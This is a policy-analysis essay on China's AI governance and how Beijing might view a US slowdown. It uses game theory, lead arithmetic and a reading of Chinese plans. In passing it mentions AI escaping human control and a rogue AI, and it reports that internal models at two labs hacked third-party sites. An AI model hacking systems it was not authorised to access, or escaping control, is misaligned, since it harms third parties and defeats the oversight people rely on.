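# Beijing's Attitude to AI Development and to a Western Slowdown

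## How Beijing makes AI policy, and what a slowdown could mean

The Chinese government made artificial intelligence a national priority in 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a long-term plan for it. China now has the only AI industry that comes close to the American one. "Beijing" here means both the government and the Chinese Communist Party, which directs it. Beijing's aims for AI also matter in American politics, because politicians in Washington who oppose slowing AI development usually cite China as their reason.

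In September 2026, American politicians often cited the race with China as a reason not to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation would lose the race to China.

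In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson laid out the reasoning in four steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China will not; therefore America cannot. The conclusion depends on the claim that China will not slow down. Thompson noticed that people around the industry often relied on this claim just after telling him they were no experts on China.

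Some specialists doubt that China drives American policy. R. David Edelman, a cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, said in Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026) that the race struck him more as a rationalisation after the fact on the American side. If he is right, better knowledge of Beijing would change fewer minds in Washington than Thompson's four steps imply, though it would still show whether the steps hold.

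### What a slowdown would slow

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by using specialised chips to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. After the developer releases the model, chips run it each time someone gives it a task, which is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power that chips supply. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, and supports American controls on chip sales to China partly for that reason.

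A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast developers make the most capable models more capable, and a pause stops that progress entirely. Neither has to stop people from using AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a pause in which companies would have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, so they could keep earning money from existing models but could not train new ones. A milder version would reserve at least 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the companies publish, leaving 5 per cent for making models stronger. Another version would let companies use AI in their own research only if that AI had finished training about nine months earlier. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not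 ask for a halt to training.

The difference between training AI models and using them matters a lot for China. Beijing's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to spread the technology through the economy, and a factory or hospital can adopt a model that already exists. A government with that aim could in principle accept a limit on training and lose less than an American company whose whole purpose is to build the strongest model, though it would still lose something because adopters want better models too.

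### Three proposals and four questions

Americans use the word "slowdown" for at least three proposals, which would affect Beijing very differently.

In a unilateral slowdown, the United States slows down, alone or with its allies, and China does not. The AI Futures Project's measures would start out as unilateral, since Washington could impose them on American companies without Beijing's agreement. The group thinks the measures would also hold China back, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

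In a mutual slowdown, both countries slow AI development, normally under an agreement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to use their planned September 2026 talks to discuss steps each could take to moderate the speed of AI development. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so.

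In another kind of slowdown, American companies ease off while Washington tightens chip controls to keep China from catching up. Amodei's plan fits this description, at least in its early stages. He wants evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. But he also asks Washington to deny China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

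A Chinese official could welcome the time that a unilateral slowdown would give China, hesitate over what China would have to give up in a mutual one, and reject a plan that denies China chips while the US slows down. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry was responding to a plan that included chip controls, so we can infer little from its reaction about how Beijing would respond to a slowdown without them.

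Asking whether Beijing "wants" a Western slowdown also runs together four separate questions:

1. Would Beijing gain from it?
2. Would Beijing say so?
3. Would Beijing slow down in return?
4. Would Beijing join an agreed slowdown?

If Washington barred American companies from training stronger models for a year but left chip sales unchanged, Beijing would probably gain, because Chinese developers would have a year to catch up. Its diplomats would have good reason not to welcome the ban publicly, since doing so would help American politicians who wanted to lift it. China would not need to slow down in return, because it would already have the benefit. But China's leaders might still sign an agreement that bound both countries if they feared losing control of the technology themselves or expected to lose an unrestricted race.

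The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that the dynamic is real. But in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan also writes that the measures each country takes at home will matter most for now, and he thinks a promise from one government is unlikely to make the other act. On that view, Beijing could do a fair amount about AI risks without joining an agreement.

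### Who decides

China's ruling party has its own bodies alongside those of the state, whose ministries sit under the State Council. Sheehan says the Party holds the real power and steers the ministries through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside them. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and the other members of the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee are at the top, followed by the 24-member Politburo. Below them, according to the Asia Society, the leading body for technology is the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party commission that took its present form in 2023. Its director, Ding Xuexiang, ranks sixth in the Standing Committee, The Wire China reports.

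The State Council issues the big development plans, including the 2017 plan and AI Plus in 2025. The ministries and agencies beneath it issue nearly all the regulations, and their priorities differ.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the economic planner, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) lean towards adoption. The NDRC had a limited role in AI policy until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The gap with the United States then alarmed the leadership, which had just spent two years cracking down on technology companies. In response, the leadership apparently made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy across the government. The NDRC also leads work on AI Plus. MIIT oversees AI in industry and does much of the technical work behind standards and regulations.

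The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of State Security tend to favour control. The CAC writes and enforces the rules for generative AI. For most of its time as an AI regulator, its main concern was content that might slip past the censors, but over the past two years it and its subordinate bodies have also begun to address other dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control. The CAC is close to the top leadership because it also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities.

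The Ministry of Science and Technology fits neither description well. It led the work on the 2017 plan and now has only an indirect role in regulation. Since 2023 it has served as the office of Ding's commission, and people there liken it to the White House's science office. It is a likely channel for explaining to the Politburo where AI research is heading.

The agencies do not form separate camps, however. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The consultancy Trivium China saw in them the familiar pairing of faster development with stronger security. The CAC also signed the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan for AI in manufacturing, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In Sheehan's account, none of these agencies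 is responsible for setting the pace of frontier research. An order to slow down would almost certainly have to come from the Party leaders above them.

### Which texts carry weight

zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index, lists 40 official Chinese documents on AI between 2017 and October 2026, and officials, newspapers and professors have published far more. In rough order, from the best evidence of what the leadership wants to the weakest:

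1. Xi's speeches and official reports of Politburo meetings. One example is the state news agency's report of a session on AI in April 2025, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).
2. State Council documents, such as AI Plus, or the opinions on AI and employment that the council's General Office issued in October 2026.
3. Ministry rules, above all the CAC's. China has no single comprehensive AI law, and most of its AI regulation consists of measures on particular technologies, as The Legal 500 explains in *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.
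4. Articles that ministers sign, remarks by ministry spokespeople, and *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. These show the line that an institution wants people to hear, and they bind no company. An article in *Qiushi* under Xi's own name belongs with his speeches.
5. The *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid under the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper.
6. Individual scholars, including those who have drafted AI laws of their own, which have no legal effect.

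The *Global Times* causes the most trouble. The China Project observed in *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) that journalists on short deadlines have long amplified the sources that are easiest to get. It cited a *Guardian* headline about state media urging China to plan to take Taiwan by force, which was based only on a *Global Times* editorial. The China scholar Alice Miller, whom 88 Bar quotes in *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports*, holds that nothing in the *Global Times* is "authoritative" in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial vehicle and does not represent the *People's Daily*. By contrast, CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the *People's Daily* as the designated platform for the Party's official views, and that paper's editors use particular pen names for authoritative commentaries.

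The *Global Times* still has some value as evidence. *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says the propaganda system has used the newspaper to send deliberately vague signals. Officials can always disown a vague signal later. The newspaper also prints both official and unofficial views. Its report on Amodei's essay carried the commerce ministry's remark alongside the opinions of three researchers, and only the ministry was speaking for the government.

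### Problems of interpretation

Experts can disagree about even the highest-ranking texts. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a research institute in Washington, reads AI Plus and related documents as a commitment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches human experts across nearly all intellectual work. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, describes the Chinese government as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that it takes AI very seriously as a tool for the economy, but that human-level machines are not its overriding goal. A document's age also matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that when the State Council issued the 2017 plan, Chinese leaders thought of AI mainly as applications such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition. The plan is therefore poor evidence of what they think about frontier models now.

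The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "AI safety" for preventing accidents and loss of control, and "AI security" for defending systems against attackers. A Chinese official can use *anquan* for either, and also for protecting the Party from unwelcome speech, as in the CAC's term "content security". Xi used the same word in April 2025 when he asked for AI development that is "beneficial, safe, and fair", as a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session put it. Sheehan keeps both meanings when he calls a new standards group under the CAC the "AI Safety/Security Working Group". An official who puts *anquan* first may mean protection against unwelcome speech, hackers, or loss of control of AI, and a reader can tell which only if the text names the danger.

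The public gets summaries of Politburo sessions, never transcripts, so outsiders do not know what the members have said to one another about an American slowdown, or whether they have discussed one. Who does what in AI policy is also partly guesswork. The leadership never announced the NDRC's role as coordinator, and Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair runs a working group on AI but could not confirm it. He describes parts of his account as informed speculation. He finds that the Chinese officials and experts best placed to talk to Americans often have no real power, and that those with power often lack the experience or inclination to talk.

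## The argument that Beijing would gain if the United States slowed down

American technology executives were citing China as a reason not to restrict their industry years before anyone prominent asked it to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on work such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's history of the idea, also cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim about China was a sales pitch.

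The argument took its present form in the spring of 2023, after Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking companies to stop developing complex AI systems for six months. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. Schmidt still took the signatories' concerns seriously. He said they "could be understated", and he wanted companies to meet quickly and discuss guardrails. At about the same time, a Microsoft executive told a Vox reporter that Chinese institutions would not slow down "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". The journalist Robert Wright criticized this remark in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*.

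Opponents of much smaller measures soon used the same argument. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Some officials in the Biden administration had by then adopted a stronger version. They thought human-level AI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on every rival. Transformer traces the American policy of cutting off China's chip supply partly to this belief.

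The Trump administration continued to treat AI as a race with China, though its officials disagreed about whether human-level AI was near. In May 2026 Trump put off signing an executive order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", Dang and Quaggin reported for the *South China Morning Post*. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). On 8 September he said that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, quotes him as saying on the same day, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese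 won't pause."

Four days later Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and politicians had to answer it on the Sunday programmes. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) quotes Speaker Johnson as telling CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Trump thought winning would itself help to deal with the risks. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, however, asked for "decisive action now so that we can slow down", as *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports.

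Johnson and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, had no objection to companies slowing down voluntarily. "If they want to slow that down, that's fine," Johnson said. Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead", and Duster quotes him telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is hard to reconcile with the fear of China, since a voluntary slowdown would reduce the American lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Perhaps the two men did not expect the companies to act, thought a slowdown safer if companies could end it at will, or minded regulation more than lost speed.

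### Four premises

A good deal has to be true before "the Chinese won't pause" settles the matter. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. If the United States slowed down, China would keep going.
2. Chinese developers could keep advancing without an American frontier to copy.
3. The resulting change in the lead would matter greatly.
4. Beijing sees matters this way.

If the first three hold, Beijing would gain from a unilateral slowdown even if no one there noticed. The fourth helps predict whether Chinese leaders would welcome the slowdown, exploit it, or trade something for it.

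People who state the first premise often mean both that China would not slow down in return and that it would refuse an agreed slowdown. The Microsoft executive predicted only that China would not slow down in return, which leaves open whether it would accept a deal. The Center for American Progress wrote that because Bessent based his argument on Chinese refusal, Chinese cooperation might change his mind, though the think tank allowed that it might not.

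Most people who campaign for a pause want a mutual one, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. His example is Pause AI, which he considers the most extreme organisation in the field and which mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign. The objection that China would not stop unilaterally does not apply to that proposal, but it does apply to proposals that Washington restrict American companies now and negotiate afterwards, as the AI Futures Project's measures would allow.

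The second premise concerns how Chinese laboratories make progress. A fast follower reproduces what a leader has already shown to work, which takes fewer resources than discovering it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to rely on American solutions to the hard problems of alignment and security. Alexander describes "fast follow" as a national strategy in which China spends about ten years catching up in chip production, accepts weaker models in the meantime, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the Americans do.

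Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years in the technology business in China and the United States, thinks Americans overstate how much Chinese laboratories copy. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he writes that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. He gives these figures as a reason to stop assuming that China relies on stolen technology and that chip controls can hold it back. But they also strengthen the case against a unilateral slowdown, because laboratories that can innovate on their own would lose little if the Americans slowed down. By the same reasoning, the people most inclined to call Chinese models copies should expect China to gain less from a slowdown than they usually say.

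The experts disagree on the fourth premise, partly because some are describing the government and others the companies. Alexander infers that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because Beijing seems calm about a lag of one or two years. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years out. Chorzempa, talking about companies, calls himself an outlier for thinking they are more committed to AGI and to recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces their successors) than most people suppose. If Sheehan is right about the government, Beijing would value closing the gap at the frontier less than Washington values keeping it open.

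Beijing could also gain from a slowdown even if the American lead did not shrink. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos could threaten the Party's rule, and that the Party probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from an American company rushing out a model than from a Chinese company it believes it controls. This is the think tank's inference about what Chinese leaders think. If it is right, an American slowdown would make China's leaders safer even if Chinese developers did not catch up at all, and Americans would lose nothing by giving them that benefit.

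### How much lead a slowdown would cost

A small calculation helps here. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it assumes that both countries normally move at the same speed.

Let the United States start L months ahead, then slow down for T months to a fraction r of its normal speed. It makes rT months of progress in that time. Some share s of Chinese progress depends on following the American frontier, and that share slows down as the Americans do. Tighter chip controls may take a further fraction c off China's speed. Chinese developers then make (1 − s(1 − r) − c)T months of progress. Add the American progress to the old lead, subtract the Chinese progress, and the result simplifies to:

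new lead = L − (1 − s)(1 − r)T + cT

If the lead is six months and American developers work at half speed for a year, then L = 6, T = 12 and r = 0.5.

| Assumption about China | American progress | Chinese progress | New lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence on the American frontier (s = 0, c = 0) | 6 months | 12 months | 0 |
| Half of progress depends on it (s = 0.5, c = 0) | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
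| The same, with tighter chip controls (s = 0.5, c = 0.25) | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The same American policy can therefore eliminate the American lead or leave it intact. The United States keeps its lead if c is at least (1 − s)(1 − r). This means tighter controls must slow China by at least as much as the United States slows itself, minus the amount China already slows from having less to follow. The last row roughly describes the combination of slowdown and chip controls that Amodei proposed.

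The result also depends on the size of the initial lead. Curtis's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* reports that Bessent put it at three to six months in April 2026. Graylin put it at two to three months. If the lead is three months, China ends up three months ahead in the first row, and the two countries end up level in the second. The same calculation applies to Schmidt's objection to the 2023 letter. A complete six-month halt would shorten the lead by six months if s = 0 and by three if s = 0.5.

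The formula leaves out at least two important things. One is that s would change over time. A developer six months behind still has six months of existing American work to learn from, so an American slowdown would hardly affect it at first. Chinese developers would run short of work to copy only as the gap closed, and they would have nobody to follow if they drew level. The early months of a slowdown would therefore probably look more like the first row of the table than the second.

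The formula also omits recursive self-improvement. It assumes steady progress, but if better AI speeds up AI research, the leading laboratory also moves faster, and giving up a month early on could shrink its lead by more than a month later. People who expect this have more reason to fear losing the lead, but usually also more reason to want a slowdown, because they think automated research could escape human control.

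If both countries agreed to work at half speed for the year, each would make six months of progress at the normal rate, and the American lead would still equal six months of normal progress. But at half speed, Chinese developers would need twelve months to reach the point where the Americans already stand. For as long as the agreement lasted, they would be a year behind instead of half a year. An American official could call this even-handed, but a Chinese official might see it as a treaty to keep China second, and he would have reason to ask for something in exchange, such as more chips.

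### What ordinary safety rules would cost

People use the argument about China against small regulations as often as against pauses, but the costs are very different. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated the cost of the kind of law that California and New York have debated, which would make the biggest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, while training a leading model costs tens of billions. People inside AI companies told him that staff time and delay would raise the figure to about 1 per cent of training costs. A second round of rules, with outside audits and devices to track the location of chips, might add another 1 per cent.

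Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute, and that a tenfold advantage is worth one or two years of lead. After both rounds of rules, the United States could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's biggest. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the rules would shorten the American lead by about three to six days.

Selling chips to China would shrink the American lead far more. Alexander cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that allowing sales of advanced chips could cut the American advantage from 10–30 times to about 2 times. By the same conversion, a fall from 10 times to 2 would shorten the lead by roughly eight to seventeen months. He notes that some of those who warn loudest about losing to China, including Sacks, have also worked to loosen chip controls. Sacks replies that Chinese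 AI running on American chips is better for America than a China that learns to make its own. Alexander disagrees because Beijing wants its own chips whatever Washington sells it.

Alexander's estimate is a good answer to the campaign against SB 1047, but not to someone who objects to an actual slowdown. Working at half speed for a year, or under the AI Futures Project's compute limits, would be a much larger sacrifice. Alexander concedes that the threat from China will be a relevant objection if regulators one day slow American AI substantially and China has by then solved its chip shortage, which he expects it to do in the 2030s.

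Graylin rejects the first premise, that China would race ahead if America slowed down. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he called this belief "complete BS", arguing that China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States or even Europe. Wright had made a similar argument in Nonzero three years earlier, relying on the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who had looked at China's new AI rules and doubted that the two countries were racing at all.

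But a government can regulate AI products strictly and still want its laboratories to go as fast as they can. Wright suggested that the Chinese rules might aim to keep research under central control rather than to slow it, though he thought central control tended to slow it anyway. Graylin said that regulation "really hasn't slowed them down that much", and Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, makes the related point that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing had regulated them. These are good reasons for Americans to stop fearing modest rules, but if the rules have barely slowed Chinese companies, they are weak evidence that Beijing would accept a limit that held those companies back substantially.

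Graylin's one example of Beijing holding its companies back is that it has made them seek approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips. But a government that wanted its companies to use Chinese chips would do the same, so the example does not show that Beijing wants slower AI development.

### Two games

The table below shows the prisoner's dilemma that Sheehan sees between the two countries. Each outcome has two invented scores, with the American score first, and higher scores are better.

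| | China slows down | China presses on |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States presses on | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows down, the United States scores 3 by slowing down too and 4 by pressing on. If China presses on, the United States scores 1 by slowing down and 2 by pressing on. The United States therefore does better by pressing on whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both press on and score 2, although each would score 3 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down wouldn't change this, because each would do better by breaking it. They would both score 3 only with an agreement that they can check and enforce.

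The scores in that table leave out the risk that the technology itself goes wrong. If there is an even chance that pressing on, by either country or both, ends in a disaster that ruins everyone and scores 0, then every outcome except the one where both slow down loses half its value.

| | China slows down | China presses on |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| United States presses on | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

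This is a stag hunt, a game named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing. In the table, if China slows down, the United States does better by slowing down too, scoring 3 rather than 2, but if China presses on, the United States does better by pressing on. Both slowing down and both pressing on are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these scores, the United States should slow down if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that China will. In the prisoner's dilemma, it should press on even if it is certain that China will slow down.

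With these scores, the first game becomes the second once the chance of disaster passes one in four. That threshold depends on the invented scores, but under any scores the game changes when each country would rather slow down together with its rival than win alone. A country might prefer this because it fears losing control of AI, or because it no longer believes the winner's prize is very large. Both countries must have this preference. If Washington feared a disaster and Beijing did not, Beijing would still press on, and Washington, knowing this, would have little reason to hold back.

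Graylin also prefers the stag hunt, but in his version the stag is superintelligence and the hares are the ordinary profits from using AI in factories and hospitals. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag alone while China collects hares, which leaves the United States in the worst position in the game. He wants both countries to hunt hares for now and go after the stag together once they understand the dangers better.

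Graylin also objects to the prisoner's dilemma because the classic version happens once, between prisoners who cannot talk. Governments deal with each other repeatedly and can see much of what the other does, so each can cooperate at first and then respond in kind. That is a sound point about most rivalries, but it fails if one side can win so completely that there is no next round, as believers in decisive strategic advantage expect. Graylin's objection therefore holds only if they are mistaken.

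In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib accept that the prize may be enormous but still argue against racing. They imagine a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should run, but if both runners are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should. As the American lead shrinks, America becomes more likely to lose, so if it fears being dominated more than it wants to dominate, it should become more willing to accept a truce. They wrote this after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that alarmed Washington, when most American commentators were drawing the opposite conclusion.

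They also consider the objection that AI is a race with momentum, in which every step ahead is worth more than the one before. They answer that when two rivals in such a race are level, an extra burst of speed gains little, and the other side can match it. That is less reassuring for a country with a lead of some months, which may think it has already reached the point where each further step gains more.

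Goldstein and Salib defend a truce, and the footrace analogy does not support one side stopping while the other continues. They propose that the two governments set up a joint AI laboratory and keep it at the frontier, with inspections modelled on New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. They admit that New START's inspections broke down after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An American who shares their fear of losing but does not believe Beijing would honour such a treaty is left with Bessent's position.

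Wright's second argument is the only one here that could justify the United States slowing down alone. He thought the most likely way for America to lose to China was for AI to take jobs and flood an already divided country with propaganda, causing disorder there while China stayed stable. He wrote in Nonzero that America was making itself the canary in the coal mine while China stood back and watched. In the first table, if China presses on regardless, the United States scores 2 for pressing on and 1 for slowing down. If pressing on carries a 60 per cent chance of ruin, the 2 falls to 0.8. If slowing down cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the 1 falls only to 0.9, and slowing down alone becomes the better choice. This holds only if most of the danger comes from America's own AI, because American restraint would reduce the danger much less if a Chinese system could do the same damage.

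### Would the lead be decisive?

The argument so far depends on how much a lead is worth. In *Sen. Banks on AI* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), Senator Jim Banks said of a Chinese victory, "They'll seize the moment and dominate us". Bessent's position, as Sheehan summarises it, is that a China with superintelligence could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep it in permanent subservience. Anthropic published a more careful version in a May 2026 paper setting out two scenarios for 2028. The paper predicted that a government controlling a model with a new military ability could field it "in weeks, not years".

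Sheehan does not find the nuclear part convincing. He told Thompson that specialists in nuclear security find the idea very hard to support. Graylin adds that a country could use a temporary lead only by launching an untested system in an all-out first strike, and that even a successful strike on China's infrastructure would bring devastating retaliation.

Graylin also doubts the argument's assumptions. He thinks progress will be continuous, with no finishing line, and that rivals can copy it. He notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. He does not think that denying China chips can preserve the American lead in models, since that lead shrank while export controls tightened. He also does not expect one winner to take everything, because the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. The Cursor example is weak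 evidence, because programmers switch easily between products of similar quality, while people who expect a single winner are worried about a system much better than anything its rivals have. The nuclear comparison is stronger, although four years would be a long time to face a hostile power with a monopoly on superintelligence.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding stresses how slowly armies and economies absorb new technology. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies for a book and found that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he applies this finding to Anthropic's paper and concludes that "weeks" is far too fast. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing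 at half the American rate. Graylin points to similar delays in the American armed forces, which can take more than a year to certify a model. Reports suggested that they planned operations against Iran with one that was 20 months old.

If Ding is right, gaining or losing a few months at the frontier would hardly affect the balance of power, and Beijing would gain little from a year-long American slowdown. He grants that recursive self-improvement could make AI spread faster than electricity did. Hacking also fits his argument poorly, because an attacker can use a model that breaks into computers without reorganising an army. In July 2026, two months after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their internal models had hacked third-party sites. Those hacks fall far short of disabling a nuclear arsenal, but they suggest that some dangerous abilities will take effect without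 decades of institutional change.

Some people want a lead for safety rather than conquest, because they think a country has time to stop and check its work only if it is well ahead. In the arithmetic above, a six-month lead would let the United States work at half speed for a year without falling behind, even if China copied nothing. Anthropic warned in its paper that a close race would discourage caution. Ding is not sure that a big lead makes anyone safer, and cites a theoretical paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors raises the danger in some conditions and lowers it in others.

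Bessent has given another reason for staying ahead, one that does not depend on decisive advantage. In May 2026 he told CNBC that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails at all because of the American lead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. By November he was saying that the two countries had to work together on AI risks while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If he is right about why Beijing is willing to talk, a unilateral slowdown that shrank the lead would make a mutual one harder to negotiate. Goldstein and Salib would instead expect a closer race to make a truce more attractive, at least to Washington. They also worry that if one side seemed about to pull far ahead, the other might decide that a war now was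 better than a war later.

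## What China's published AI plans aim for

How much Beijing would gain from an American slowdown depends partly on what it wants AI for, and it has explained much of that in its published plans. The government publishes them as working instructions for ministries and provinces, which use them to learn what to fund. Officials' careers can depend on the results.

### First place by 2030

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set three deadlines, each with targets for China's standing in AI and the size of its AI industry.

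| Deadline | Where Chinese AI should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading throughout, and the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

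The council also ordered yearly assessments of progress. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Chinese developers had built seven of the 28 strongest language models on one index, second only to American developers. That month NDRC head Zheng Shanjie cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The State Council had chosen the same figure nine years earlier.

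The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan describes AI as a race more openly than China's other main plans do. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims for a "first-mover advantage". It also acknowledges that China had no major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan promotes research and adoption more or less together. Breakthroughs in theory were meant to feed new industries, and civilian and military researchers were meant to share their findings.

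AGI does not appear in the plan. The closest goal is research on systems that combine people and machines, whose learning and reflection should "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Natural language processing, the field that produced today's frontier models, comes last in a list of eight key technologies. The Carnegie Endowment is therefore right to warn against using the plan as a guide to current thinking about such models. But the 2030 goal still stands, and it concerns China's position relative to other countries. It would be easier to reach if only the United States slowed down, and harder if both countries slowed down in a way that kept the United States ahead.

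Xi Jinping's own views are harder to find. The Politburo holds a study session about every six weeks, at which an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. Before April 2025, only one session had been devoted to AI, in 2018. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counted the official report of the April 2025 session among the very few direct statements Xi has made on AI.

In CSET's translation of the report, Xi told his colleagues that China had to "face disparities head-on" and "win superiority in the field of AI". He said this required breakthroughs in basic theory and China's own high-end chips and basic software. But the goal in the official headline was AI "strongly oriented toward applications", and the strengths Xi listed are mostly advantages in using AI rather than inventing it: plentiful data, a complete set of industries, many places to use AI and a huge market.

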